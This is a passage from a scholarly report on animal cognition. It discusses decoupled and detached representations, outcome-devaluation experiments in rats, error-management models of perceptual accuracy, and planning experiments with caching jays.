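The choice of test affects how common we should expect decoupled representations to be. Sterelny considers whether animals' knowledge of space and of causes might be decoupled, but finds no clear evidence that either supports a broad range of behaviour. Despite the vervet example, he conjectures that there may have been no genuine decoupled representations until great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states. Papineau expects them to be much more widespread, because his test requires only that an animal use one representation for different things when it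 wants different things.

The frog shows why even this can't be taken for granted, since it uses separate visual information for each of its ends. An animal that uses a tree for both shade and fruit might work the same way. Papineau suggests that seeing shadow might lead it to seek shade and seeing fruit might lead it to climb, without any representation of the tree that serves both.

### Stimulus, response and outcome

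If an animal can learn to respond to a sound in one way when hungry and in another when thirsty, then what it hears is decoupled by Papineau's test. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of learning from reward, and only one of them would give this result, so an animal's ability to learn does not by itself show that it has decoupled representations.

In stimulus-response learning, a reward strengthens the connection between a stimulus and the response the animal has just made. The animal doesn't register which outcome the response produces. If food rewards have taught it to press a lever when a bell rings, it will press whether or not it wants the food. In response-outcome learning, the animal also registers the outcome, so it will press only if it wants that outcome.

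An experimenter can tell these apart by lowering the outcome's value after training, a method called outcome devaluation. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. They then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters typically produce such an aversion by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they eat the food, which makes them ill.

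Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. Withholding the food was essential because the rats could otherwise have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Without it, they had to rely on what they already knew. Stimulus-response learning can't easily explain the result, because the reward had strengthened pressing in both groups and neither had pressed the lever while learning the aversion.

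The control group had also been ill and had also developed an aversion to one of its foods, so neither of these could explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson ran a further test to check that the two aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they had come to dislike was the one that pressing produced.

### Evidence of belief and evidence of desire

Dickinson and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes later proposed that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action results from a desire for an outcome combining rationally with a belief that the action brings about that outcome. *Actions and Habits* explains how to test for each. The desire criterion requires the action to change when the outcome's value changes. The belief criterion requires this change to depend on the relation between the action and the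 outcome. Adams and Dickinson's comparison of earned and free food is relevant to both criteria.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe behaviour that looks purposeful but fails. A pigeon has learned that food reliably follows a small visual stimulus, and it pecks at the stimulus. The experimenter then changes the rule so that any peck cancels the food. At first the pigeon pecks on every trial and gets nothing. Because food no longer follows the stimulus, the pecking dies away. But as soon as the pigeon stops pecking, food follows the stimulus again and the pecking resumes. The bird whose record they show went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

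Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that behaviour under such a rule might still rest on a belief. Chicks in a similar experiment kept approaching a food bowl although they got food only about 30 per cent of the time, which might be often enough to sustain a belief that approaching brings food. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't explain the cycle. The pigeon starts pecking again because food arrives when it holds back, and this should weaken a belief that pecking brings food. The reply seems convincing for the pigeon. The bird registers that food is coming, but that state leads it to peck regardless of what pecking achieves.

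But a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one. Heyes and Dickinson describe how an experimenter might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. If the rats went on responding as before, that wouldn't show that they weren't acting on a desire. Earlier experiments by Dickinson and Dawson had found that the shift from hunger to thirst changes what rats do only if they have already consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats apparently need this experience to learn what each is worth to them when they are thirsty. Papineau's rat with the bell would probably need similar experience before its thirst led it to pull the chain.

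### How much the rats' knowledge can do

Papineau argues that Sterelny's own account of Dickinson's experiments commits him to decoupled representations in rats. Sterelny holds that the rats need not reason in sophisticated ways about their goals, provided they have a fairly fine-grained set of drives and their learned responses are sensitive to those drives. Papineau agrees, but argues that if what a rat does on hearing a bell depends on which drive is active, its representation of the bell is decoupled by the motivational test. It would then be hard to maintain that decoupling evolved only with the great apes.

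Dickinson and others found that rats stop pressing a lever if food arrives just as often when they don't press. But if a brief flash precedes each delivery that comes without a press, the rats learn to press, apparently judging that the flash accounts for some of the food and the lever for the rest. Sterelny says that even this isn't a decoupled representation, because the experiments show the rats using their causal knowledge only to press levers.

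Papineau agrees, and thinks he can explain why. Seeing an eagle or hearing a bell temporarily changes the state of a perceptual system, and other parts of the animal may be able to use that change in various ways. But a rat's knowledge that pressing brings food may just be its disposition to press when hungry. If so, the rat couldn't use that knowledge for anything else. He suspects that most animals store most of their general causal knowledge this way.

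The devaluation results count somewhat against this explanation. A rat that has developed an aversion to one kind of pellet is still hungry, so "press when hungry" misdescribes its disposition. It would have to be disposed to press when it wants those particular pellets. Papineau can accept this, because he allows fine-grained drives. But the more closely the disposition follows the current value of a particular outcome, the more the rat seems to have a separate record of what pressing produces.

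A single-lever experiment also leaves open the problem of the frog that snaps only when hungry. Devaluation makes the rats press less, but pressing less may not be a second response. A more informative series of experiments taught thirsty rats several responses whose outcomes differed in flavour. The experimenters then made one flavour less attractive by pairing it with illness, or more attractive by pairing it with sugar. In a test that again provided no outcomes, the rats made the response for that flavour correspondingly less or more often than the others. These rats could direct their behaviour towards one outcome or another according to its current value. This is closer to what Papineau's test requires, though all the outcomes still relieved thirst.

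### The effect of further training

Adams then showed that the amount of training matters. He gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500, and then devalued the food. Devaluation made the rats with less training press less, but those with more training pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. The usual explanation is that their pressing had become a habit, which the lever could prompt whether or not the rat wanted the food.

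If so, the same rat may start with a response that depends on what it wants and end with one that doesn't. So we should be careful about using one test to judge whether a species is capable of decoupled representation. A habit also doesn't show that the earlier state has gone. According to *Actions and Habits*, the two systems work in parallel and their effects add up, so the rat may still know what pressing produces while a strong habit keeps it pressing.

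Later experiments have complicated the view that actions begin as goal-directed and turn into habits. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested 11 rats after 2 days of training, 11 after 8 days and 10 after 16 days. For an hour before the test, the rats could eat either ordinary chow or the food they had been earning. Rats trained for 8 days pressed less after filling up on the earned food, but those trained for 2 or 16 days did not. This suggests that rats may need time to learn what food a response produces before they can take that food's value into account.

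Some rats remain sensitive to devaluation even after very long training. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. After 50 training sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed less if they were given alcohol beforehand than if they were given sugar. The group's sensitivity did not change significantly between the two tests, although some rats became more sensitive and others less.

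How often the reward comes may be as important as how long training lasts. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats had two levers, presented one after the other, that each produced a different food. After extensive training, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule also received more food overall, which may have contributed to the difference.

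Attempts to produce habits in people with more training have mostly failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five such failures. More recently, in *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one or three days to press keys for money, then made one of the outcomes cost them money. The additional training had no effect on how much they adjusted. Students who seemed to act out of habit were often those for whom the devaluation had been less effective, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same when they reanalysed data from two earlier experiments that had used food. In many cases of supposed habit, people may therefore have kept working for something they still wanted.

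The same mistake is possible with animals, and it would make decoupled states look rarer than they are. Good experiments check that the animal has lost interest in the outcome, or at least that it has had its fill. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes one such design. Each mouse takes the test twice, once after drinking the flavour it has been earning and once after drinking another flavour, and the experimenters compare how much it drank each time. Mice with limited training drank similar amounts both times, but pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

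### Whether the objection also works against Papineau

A critic can repeat the redescription objection here. Papineau sees one representation of a fruit tree combining with two motives, but the critic can suppose that the animal has two states, "tree while hot" and "tree while hungry", each leading to one response. The animal must register its hunger somehow, so hunger could be just another cue. Formally, treating the pair (t, m) as a single input is no harder than treating (t, b) as one.

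Papineau could reply that "tree while hungry" isn't a belief-like state, because its function is to get food. The critic could accept this and still argue that the animal may have no belief-like states at all, only pushmi-pullyu representations that need two triggers, one outside the body and one inside.

Outcome devaluation provides a better answer. A state like "tree while hungry" can lead straight to climbing only if evolution or learning has connected the two. Such a connection is easy to imagine because trees and hunger have occurred together throughout the lives of the animal and its ancestors. But Adams and Dickinson's rats had never encountered the lever while averse to the pellets it produced, and neither had their ancestors. When they did encounter it, pressing produced no food, so they could not learn from the pellets what to do. The critic can still say the rats had a state of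 "lever while averse to these pellets" that led to less pressing, but must explain where the connection came from. The obvious explanation is that the rats combined what they had learned about pressing with what they later learned about the pellets, which requires two separate states.

The experiments with thirst are consistent with this answer. The rats had to sample the sugar solution and the pellets while thirsty before their behaviour changed, but sampling them didn't involve making the trained response. So the rats could learn from sampling what the outcomes were worth to a thirsty rat, without connecting thirst directly to the response.

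A critic might say that the lever reminds the rat of the pellets, and that being reminded of something disgusting makes the rat less inclined to do anything. The rat would then not need to know what pressing produces. The free food in Adams and Dickinson's design is some evidence against this, because if any reminder of a disgusting food were enough, the control rats should have pressed less too. But the lever may have reminded the rats more strongly of the food they earned with it. The experiments with several responses and flavours also count against the objection, because a general loss of enthusiasm would not explain why the rats avoided one response more than another. They are weaker evidence if each response has its own lever, because each lever could remind the rat of the flavour earned with it.

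The fruit tree example is harder to defend against the critic than the rat example, because an animal in its usual surroundings may have had plenty of opportunity to acquire a separate response for each motive. Heyes and Dickinson make a similar point about the "search images" of predators and the "cognitive maps" of bees. Where evolution has fitted an animal's behaviour to its surroundings, the behaviour will look rational whether or not the animal is combining beliefs with desires. To find out whether it is, an experimenter has to change the usual relations between the animal's actions and their results.

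## Why a state with many uses should be accurate

Devaluation experiments test whether an animal can put what it knows to a new use. A conjecture by Sterelny suggests that accuracy is a less direct sign of belief-like states. He says natural selection can favour an error-prone mechanism over a more accurate one if the error-prone mechanism's mistakes do less harm. But he thinks this holds only where the tracking state drives one type of behaviour. No single behaviour determines how harmful a decoupled state's mistakes are, so a lineage that evolves such states should also evolve reliable ways of forming them.

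If he is right, a state that errs mostly in one convenient direction probably serves one behaviour, and a state that rarely errs in either direction may well serve many.

### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

The first half of the conjecture belongs to error management theory, which Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues set out in *The evolution of error*. An animal trying to detect predators can react to one that isn't there (a false positive) or fail to notice one that is (a false negative). If one mistake does more harm than the other, and the animal can't be certain, it may do best to make the less harmful one more often. For example, mistaking a stick for a snake does little harm, but failing to notice a snake can be fatal. Engineers make smoke alarms sensitive enough for burnt toast to set them off because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

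### Autzen's model

Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tested the conjecture with a simple model. Either a predator is present (S₁) or it isn't (S₂). The animal is in a tracking state that indicates a predator (T₁) or one that indicates none (T₂), and it then either tries to escape (C₁) or stays where it is and feeds (C₂). The payoff V depends on the situation and the behaviour, so V₁₂ is the payoff for staying put when there is a predator. In the tightly linked version, T₁ always leads to escape and T₂ always to feeding. This covers the reed warbler's robust tracking as well as detection systems, since the warbler's state also has one response. If animals meet predators independently of one another, selection favours the mechanism with the highest expected payoff:

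fitness = P(S₁)[P(T₁|S₁)V₁₁ + P(T₂|S₁)V₁₂] + P(S₂)[P(T₁|S₂)V₂₁ + P(T₂|S₂)V₂₂]

Here P(T₂|S₁) is the false negative rate and P(T₁|S₂) the false positive rate.

Autzen compares two mechanisms, which we can call calm and jumpy. The calm one has 5 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, and the jumpy one has the reverse. The right response pays 1 in either situation, running from nothing pays 0.5, and staying put near a predator pays 0.1. If a predator is present half the time, the calm mechanism's fitness is

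0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.943,

and the jumpy one's is 0.953. The jumpy mechanism wins, as one would expect when false negatives are the expensive mistake. But if a predator is present only 1 per cent of the time, the calm mechanism scores 0.974 and the jumpy one 0.950. The ranking flips although no mistake has become cheaper or dearer.

Jumpiness helps only when there is a predator and hurts only when there isn't. Compared with the calm mechanism, the jumpy one gains an average of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 on each occasion with a predator and loses 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 on each occasion without one. If only one occasion in a hundred involves a predator, it gains 0.045 once and loses 0.025 ninety-nine times. The two mechanisms do equally well when predators are present about 36 per cent of the time. Autzen therefore accuses Sterelny of the base-rate fallacy, for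 considering how harmful each mistake is but not how often the animal is in a position to make it. The ranking also flips if the whole population faces each predator together, which requires a different measure of fitness.

Autzen's accusation depends on reading Sterelny strictly, as claiming that selection can favour the mechanism with more false positives if and only if false positives are the less harmful mistake. Sterelny wrote that selection can favour the more error-prone mechanism, and this is true in Autzen's own model. If predators are present 40 per cent of the time, the jumpy mechanism makes more mistakes overall (8 per cent against 7) but is still slightly fitter (0.952 against 0.949). So Autzen has shown that we can't predict an animal's bias just from how harmful each kind of mistake is, but Sterelny's first claim is still true in its weaker form.

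Base rates also affect what we can conclude from false alarms. Artiga has suggested that the hairs that trigger a cockroach's escape probably do so mostly when no predator is around. Suppose the cockroach has the calm mechanism's error rates and predators are present 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15,

which Autzen gives as 0.16. About 85 per cent of its alarms are false, yet the mechanism is right about 95 per cent of the time, since it is nearly always silent when it should be. If predators were present half the time, the same mechanism would give a false alarm only about once in twenty alarms. An observer who counted how often cockroaches run from nothing would therefore learn as much about the local toads as about the cockroach's accuracy.

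### When the link is loose

To model a decoupled state, Autzen adds background information, B, so that T and B together determine the response. T alone only makes some behaviours more probable than others. The animal may have any number of behaviours, but Autzen sorts them into two classes, those that aim at avoiding the predator and those that don't, and gives every behaviour in a class the same payoff in a given situation. The model is otherwise much as before, but T₁ no longer guarantees avoidance and T₂ no longer rules it out.

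One mechanism counts as more reliable than another if it has a lower rate of one mistake and no higher rate of the other. By this standard neither the calm nor the jumpy mechanism is more reliable. Autzen shows that fitness rises as false negatives become rarer, with false positives held fixed, and takes this to vindicate Sterelny's claim that selection favours reliable mechanisms for decoupled states. From his formula we can work out how fast fitness rises with P(T₁|S₁), the chance of noticing a predator that is there:

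P(S₁) × [P(C₁|T₁) − P(C₁|T₂)] × (V₁₁ − V₁₂)

The term in square brackets measures how much the tracking state changes what the animal does. With a tight link, it is 1. If the animal takes avoiding action 80 per cent of the time in T₁ and 20 per cent of the time in T₂, it is 0.6, and any improvement in accuracy is worth only 60 per cent as much as with a tight link. Autzen also considers an animal whose chance of taking any given action is the same in both states. The term is then zero, and accuracy no longer matters because the state has no effect on what the animal does.

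So selection also favours reliable mechanisms when the link is tight, and favours them less strongly when it is loose. This makes it harder to recognise decoupled states by their accuracy. It fits better with the philosopher Bence Nanay's view that being correct is an advantage for representations directly involved in guiding action, but not for all representations.

However, the weaker pressure comes largely from how the model represents a loose link. In the model, failing to avoid a real predator always brings the same low payoff, so background information never leads the animal to a better response. Its only effect is to sometimes stop the animal from acting when it should. A vervet that watches a distant eagle instead of hiding has used the distance to choose a better response, and it still needs to be right about the eagle.

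Putting all responses into two classes also makes the same mistake the less harmful one for every use of the state. The term in square brackets applies equally to the benefit of fewer false positives, so it cancels out when we compare the calm and jumpy mechanisms, and they still do equally well at 36 per cent. Loosening the link makes the choice between them matter less, but gives no reason to prefer an unbiased mechanism. Autzen's model therefore neither supports nor really tests Sterelny's claim that the reason for bias disappears. A proper test needs a state with at least two uses that differ in which mistake is less harmful.

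### One state, two decisions

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. A young baboon keeps track of whether the dominant male is near, and uses this to decide whether to steal food and whether to stand up to a bigger youngster. The male will beat it for stealing if he is near, but standing up to the youngster is safe only if he is there to break up the fight. Suppose a beating does 10 units of harm and a missed opportunity does 2. A false negative (judging the male absent when he is near) leads to a beating when the baboon is deciding whether to steal, while a false positive (judging him near when he is absent) leads to one when it is deciding whether to fight.

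Suppose the male is near half the time. The table gives the average cost per decision for four baboons.

| Baboon | False negatives | False positives | Stealing | Fighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy | 5% | 25% | 0.50 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| Calm | 25% | 5% | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.80 |
| Balanced | 12% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Sharp-eyed | 5% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The jumpy baboon is a good thief but gets into fights it can't win, while the calm one avoids those fights but is a poor thief. The balanced baboon's senses are no better than theirs, but it does better overall because it leans neither way. Only the sharp-eyed baboon steals better than the jumpy one and avoids losing fights better than the calm one. The reasoning Sterelny needed is that a bias that suits one decision harms the other, while better discrimination helps with both.

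The argument works only if opposite errors are more harmful for the two decisions, and if both decisions come up often enough. If more than about 73 per cent of the baboon's decisions were about stealing, the jumpy baboon would do better than the balanced one. The vervet has three responses to eagles, but missing an eagle may be the more harmful mistake for all of them, and then its eagle state could be as biased as any detection system. Variety of ends should therefore favour accuracy more than variety of responses does, so the argument applies best to states that pass Papineau's motivational test.

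### Signals that are better for every decision

The sharp-eyed baboon illustrates a general result that the mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, three conditions on a pair of signals are equivalent:

- The worse signal is a garbled version of the better one, so that one could produce it by taking the better signal and adding noise.
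- Any strategy that is possible with the worse signal is also possible with the better one.
- Every decision-maker who uses the signals rationally does at least as well with the better one, whatever the costs of mistakes and whatever they believed beforehand.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this way. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if one signal is not a garbled version of another, the first is strictly better than the second for some decision. Neither of Autzen's two mechanisms is a garbled version of the other, so which is better depends on what the animal needs to decide and how common predators are.

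Blackwell's ranking also deals with a case that Autzen raises against Sterelny. If we judge reliability by false negatives first, a mechanism with 5 per cent false negatives and 50 per cent false positives counts as more reliable than one with 6 per cent false negatives and 5 per cent false positives. Yet Autzen calculates that the first is less fit (0.75 against 0.81), and he concludes that the truth of Sterelny's conjecture depends on what we mean by "reliable". But an animal with the second mechanism could raise additional alarms at random, on about 47 per cent of the occasions when the mechanism is silent. It would then have the same 50 per cent false positives as the first, but only about 3 per cent false negatives. By Blackwell's standard, selection has favoured the more informative mechanism, and the problem comes from the odd definition of reliability.

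The theorem shows only that a more informative signal is at least as good as a less informative one, without counting the resources needed to produce it. The vision scientist David Marr thought that natural selection had shaped human vision to describe the world truly because this allowed more flexible behaviour. But, in a passage that Hoffman and Singh (2012) quote, he added that this required a more complex analysis, which takes more time and a bigger brain. A lineage might do better with some inaccuracy, even in a state with many uses.

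### Accurate about what

Donald Hoffman doubts that perception shows us how things are, partly on the basis of simulations. According to *The Interface Theory of Perception*, accurate perceptions in these simulations were never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that the simulations gave each creature only one task. They imagine a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. For choosing where to spawn, it could perceive fresh and very salty pools as alike, since its eggs would die in both. But if it also eats larvae that live in fresh pools, it needs to tell the two kinds of pool apart.

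In their own simulations, Berke and colleagues had agents see each of eleven quantities of a resource as one of two colours. The colour an agent saw for each quantity stayed the same across tasks, but the agent knew what each task rewarded and could choose a different colour when the task changed. A perceptual system counted as accurate if each colour covered an unbroken range of quantities. After 1,500 generations, accurate systems were the most common kind in 8 per cent of runs with one task, 12 per cent with five tasks and 97 per cent with 2,000. With two tasks, they were the most common kind in every run when the tasks differed sharply, but in only about one run in ten when the tasks were nearly identical.

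An agent in these simulations has something like a decoupled state, because it can respond to the same colour differently for different purposes. But Berke and colleagues assume this arrangement and don't show that it would evolve. If perception could change with the task, it might be distorted in whatever way suited each task, and the agent would then have a separate state for each use.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general version of the result. If several tasks share one fixed way of perceiving, the best system distinguishes two conditions whenever they differ in value for some task the animal faces, provided it has enough distinct percepts. If two conditions never differ in value, the system can treat them as the same without doing worse on any task. Adding tasks may increase the number of distinctions the system needs, but never reduces it. So even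 a state with many uses only needs to be accurate about differences that matter to at least one of them.

### Accuracy as a sign of belief

Accuracy alone is poor evidence that a state is belief-like. The reed warbler benefits from judging eggs correctly even if it uses that judgement for only one behaviour, and Autzen's model leads us to expect accuracy in such cases.

Biased behaviour is also poor evidence that a creature lacks accurate beliefs, because the bias may lie in how it decides. McKay and Efferson (2010) show in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that a decision-maker with perfectly accurate beliefs should still make the less harmful mistake more often. If one mistake is z times as harmful as the other, the decision-maker should guard against the worse one whenever the chance of being in a situation where it could occur is above 1/(1 + z). For the baboon, z is 5, so if it could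 register how likely the male is to be near, it should steal only when that chance is below one in six and fight only when it is above five in six. It would be cautious in both decisions even with an unbiased estimate of that chance.

Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a man who accepts a bet with a 1 per cent chance of winning 10,000 dollars and a 99 per cent chance of losing one dollar. He will almost certainly lose, but he has not misjudged the odds. In their experiment, unequal costs changed what people chose, while a prompt meant to activate biased thinking had no detectable effect. Johnson and colleagues reply that evolution may still have built some biases into belief itself, because acting on a biased belief can be quicker or easier than working out the odds and costs each time.

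Whether caution about one decision spreads to others is more telling than overall accuracy. Suppose harsher beatings make the baboon warier of stealing. If its estimate of whether the male is near has shifted, it should also become bolder in fights, as though he were around more often. If only its decision about stealing has changed, it should fight no more than before. But a baboon with a separate detection system for each decision might also confine its caution to stealing. As with the vervet's eagle state, an experimenter could rule this out by teaching the baboon a new sign of the male's presence when it might steal, and seeing whether it relies on that sign when it might fight.

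## Representing what is not present

The young baboon's problem is harder when the dominant male is out of sight. It may have to rely on only a sound from behind a rock or its memory of where he went that morning. Many researchers treat the use of such memories as the mark of real representation, whether or not the animal can use them for many purposes. According to Barton and Barrett in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, when comparative psychologists speak of cognition, they typically mean that an animal forms inner representations that can stand in for absent stimuli.

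### Cued and detached representations

The distinction between cued and detached representations comes from Gärdenfors's *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (1995). He counts something as a representation only if it adds information to sensory input, as when a bird sees an object as food. The added information may be wrong, so a representation can be mistaken.

By this standard, Gärdenfors doubts that a snake represents the mouse it hunts, an example he takes from Sjölander. The snake strikes by sight or by sensing heat. The mouse usually runs some distance before it dies, and the snake finds it by smell. Even if the mouse drops dead in front of its eyes, the snake follows the smell trail. To swallow the mouse, it then finds the head by touch alone. Gärdenfors concludes that the snake has no shared state for "mouse", but three separate systems, each of which takes over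 when the one before has finished.

A cat combines what it learns about a mouse from its eyes, ears, nose and paws. If the mouse disappears behind one side of a curtain, the cat expects it to appear at the other side, and it will wait outside a mouse-hole even when it can't sense a mouse. Gärdenfors therefore thinks the cat has a central representation of the mouse. But if the cat saw the mouse go into the hole, this representation is still cued, because that recent sight triggered it.

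A detached representation needs no such trigger. His example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves, and returns to fish for termites with the stick. He thinks we can't explain this unless the chimpanzee represents a stick and its use before there is a stick to see.

The example is less clear than it looks, because the chimpanzee has just been at the termite hill. The hill may have brought a stick to mind, much as a crunching sound in a closet brings a mouse to a cat's mind. But crunching is a sign of a mouse, while a termite hill is not a sign of a stick. So whether the animal has had a recent sign of the thing it represents seems a better test than whether something recent prompted the representation. By that test, the chimpanzee's representation is detached and the waiting cat's is not.

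Gärdenfors grants that detachment comes in degrees. There is no sharp line between a cat that waits at the hole for a minute and one that comes back the next morning. Other writers require less. *Chemero (2009), Chapter 3* (2011), notes on a book by the philosopher Anthony Chemero, quotes his definition of a "decouplable" representation, which can sometimes do its job when its target is not causing it. The cat's representation meets this condition as soon as the cat can no longer sense the mouse. Despite the name, the condition does not concern how many responses a state can guide.

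Gärdenfors calls the system of all an animal's detached representations its inner environment. He builds on Kenneth Craik's 1943 suggestion that an organism with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out actions there before risking them. The model has to be fairly accurate, since a monkey that imagines branches where there are none will soon fall to its death. As one test for a spatial inner environment, Gärdenfors suggests checking whether an animal takes a new short cut once an obstacle is gone.

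### Stand-ins for the absent

While Gärdenfors was mainly interested in sorting representations into kinds, the philosopher John Haugeland wanted to say what a representation is, and absence was central to his answer. In a passage quoted in *representing plants* (2017), he says that plants that track the sun with their leaves need not represent it, because the sun itself can guide them. But if something is not always present, something else may guide behaviour in its place, and Haugeland calls this stand-in a representation.

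Clark and Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994) used this idea against researchers who hoped to explain all behaviour without representations. Those researchers could point to successful robots with no inner model of the world. Clark and Toribio replied that the surroundings always supplied a signal the robots could use. Other problems are "representation-hungry", because what the agent has to deal with is absent or takes forms that have little in common physically. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026) gives the pope's belongings as an example of the latter, since his ring looks nothing like his robes.

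Clark and Toribio use macaques as an example of representing what is absent. Support from a high-ranking female often decides a fight, and monkeys that groom such females tend to get it. Other macaques avoid contests with a monkey they have seen grooming one, even long after the grooming has stopped. Nothing they can see at the time shows which monkeys have this support, so they seem to need an inner record of who does. Clark and Toribio thought nobody had yet provided an explanation that did without representations, though they did not say that none was possible.

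Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, object that absence alone gives us no reason to posit a representation. A woman who has walked round a sideboard in her hallway for years might follow the same curve in the dark after somebody removes it. Nothing in her has changed, so if she didn't need to represent the sideboard when it was there, she doesn't need to now. Degenaar and Myin say the same about imagining. If imagining partially re-enacts perceiving, and perceiving involves no representations, then imagining need not involve any either.

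They seem right that absence isn't enough. But the woman's curve is a habit that took years to form, and she would probably need more practice to lose it. Planning is harder to explain as a habit. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that even if we can explain thought about absent things without representations, planning over time would still be very hard to explain without them. If a man buys paint on Friday so that he can decorate on Sunday, he may have no habit of buying paint, and he can't learn what he intends to do on Sunday from anything in the shop.

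Facchin objects that when a target is absent, an agent's surroundings usually supply the information it needs. A visitor who lands at an airport 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral can reach the cathedral by following signs, reading maps and asking people, even if she has never been to Milan and has no inner map of it. Facchin may be right about much human behaviour, but an ant far from its nest has no signs to follow.

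### An ant's way home

A foraging ant may wander along a winding path, find food, and then head straight for a nest it can't see. It does this by path integration, also called dead reckoning, in which an animal keeps a running sum of its movements. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, treats this as a particularly simple case of an animal learning a fact about the world. If v₁, v₂, …, vₙ are the stretches the ant has walked since leaving the nest, each with a length and a direction, its position relative to the nest is

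p = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ,

and the way home is −p.

Suppose the ant walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north. The sum of these movements is (30, 40), so the nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. If the ant then walks 30 metres west, the sum becomes (0, 40), and the nest is 40 metres due south. The ant can forget the route as long as it keeps the sum. Gallistel points out that the sum must not fade with time. If it shrank by half while the ant rested at (30, 40), the ant would walk 25 metres and start looking for the nest halfway home.

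The record can also be wrong. If an experimenter moves a desert ant that is heading home, the ant follows the course that would have taken it home from where it was picked up. The ant receives no signal from the nest on the way, so the record is a fairly good example of detachment, even though it changes with every step the ant takes.

Path integration also shows a weakness in Gärdenfors's short-cut test. An ant that walked round a wall on its way out could go straight home if the wall had gone, using only its running sum. Bees provide better evidence of something like a map. In an experiment by Menzel and others that Gallistel describes, bees had repeatedly flown between the hive and one feeding place, and knew about a second place only from other bees' dances. When they found no food at the usual place, they flew around for a while and then headed straight for the second, provided that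 the two places lay in similar enough directions from the hive. If the usual place is at a and the second at b, both measured from the hive, the course from the first to the second is b − a. The bees had never flown this course or seen a dance for it, so they apparently worked it out from the two locations.

An ant's record may serve only to get it home, which would make the record detached but not decoupled. A representation of a fruit tree in plain view can be decoupled without being detached.

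| | One use | Several uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Cued** | A cockroach registers a gust and turns to run | An animal sees a fruit tree and uses it for shade or for food |
| **Detached** | An ant keeps a record of its way home | A bee remembers a feeding place, flies to it from different starting points, and dances to direct other bees there |

The table simplifies the insect cases. Animals can also use path integration to record where they found food, and an ant that did so would have more than one use for its running sum. The bee's uses of its memory all help it collect food, so the memory has response breadth but would not pass Papineau's motivational test. A woman's belief that it will rain tomorrow is a clearer example of a state with both features.

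### Planning for a need not yet felt

Gärdenfors accepted that apes plan, but thought they plan only for needs they already have. A hungry chimpanzee that makes a tool has to represent the tool in advance, but not its hunger, which it already feels. To plan for tomorrow's hunger, an animal would need a detached representation of the need itself, and he saw no evidence of this in any species but ours. He didn't think squirrels that hoard for the winter were planning for a future need, because they go on gathering food even if someone fills their stores. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is the claim that other animals can't act for needs they don't currently have.

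The best-known evidence against it comes from scrub-jays, which store food in hiding places, or caches. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. On six consecutive days, each bird started the day in one of two compartments. It got food immediately in one and only after two hours in the other. The birds could cache food in both compartments on the sixth evening, and at no other time. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, the eight birds cached an average of 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they were not hungry at the time. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different food for breakfast, and the jays preferred to cache in each compartment the food it had lacked.

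One associative explanation of such results is that when a jay recovers food it needs, it remembers having put it there and becomes more likely to do the same again. This can't explain the breakfast experiments, because the birds had only one chance to cache and no earlier result to learn from. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested another explanation, which Amodio and colleagues call compensatory caching. Jays may tend to store a food in places they don't associate with it. This would spread out their supplies and limit what a thief could take, without requiring the jays to think about the next day.

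Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which compensatory caching and planning should lead to opposite results. For nine days, nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation and found peanuts and macadamia nuts on alternate days. A bird that started in compartment A with peanuts would find macadamias there on the fourth day and peanuts again on the seventh. Since it had found peanuts there twice and macadamias only once, compensatory caching would lead it to store macadamias in A. But if the pattern continued, it would find macadamias in A on the tenth day, so a bird that planned ahead should store peanuts there.

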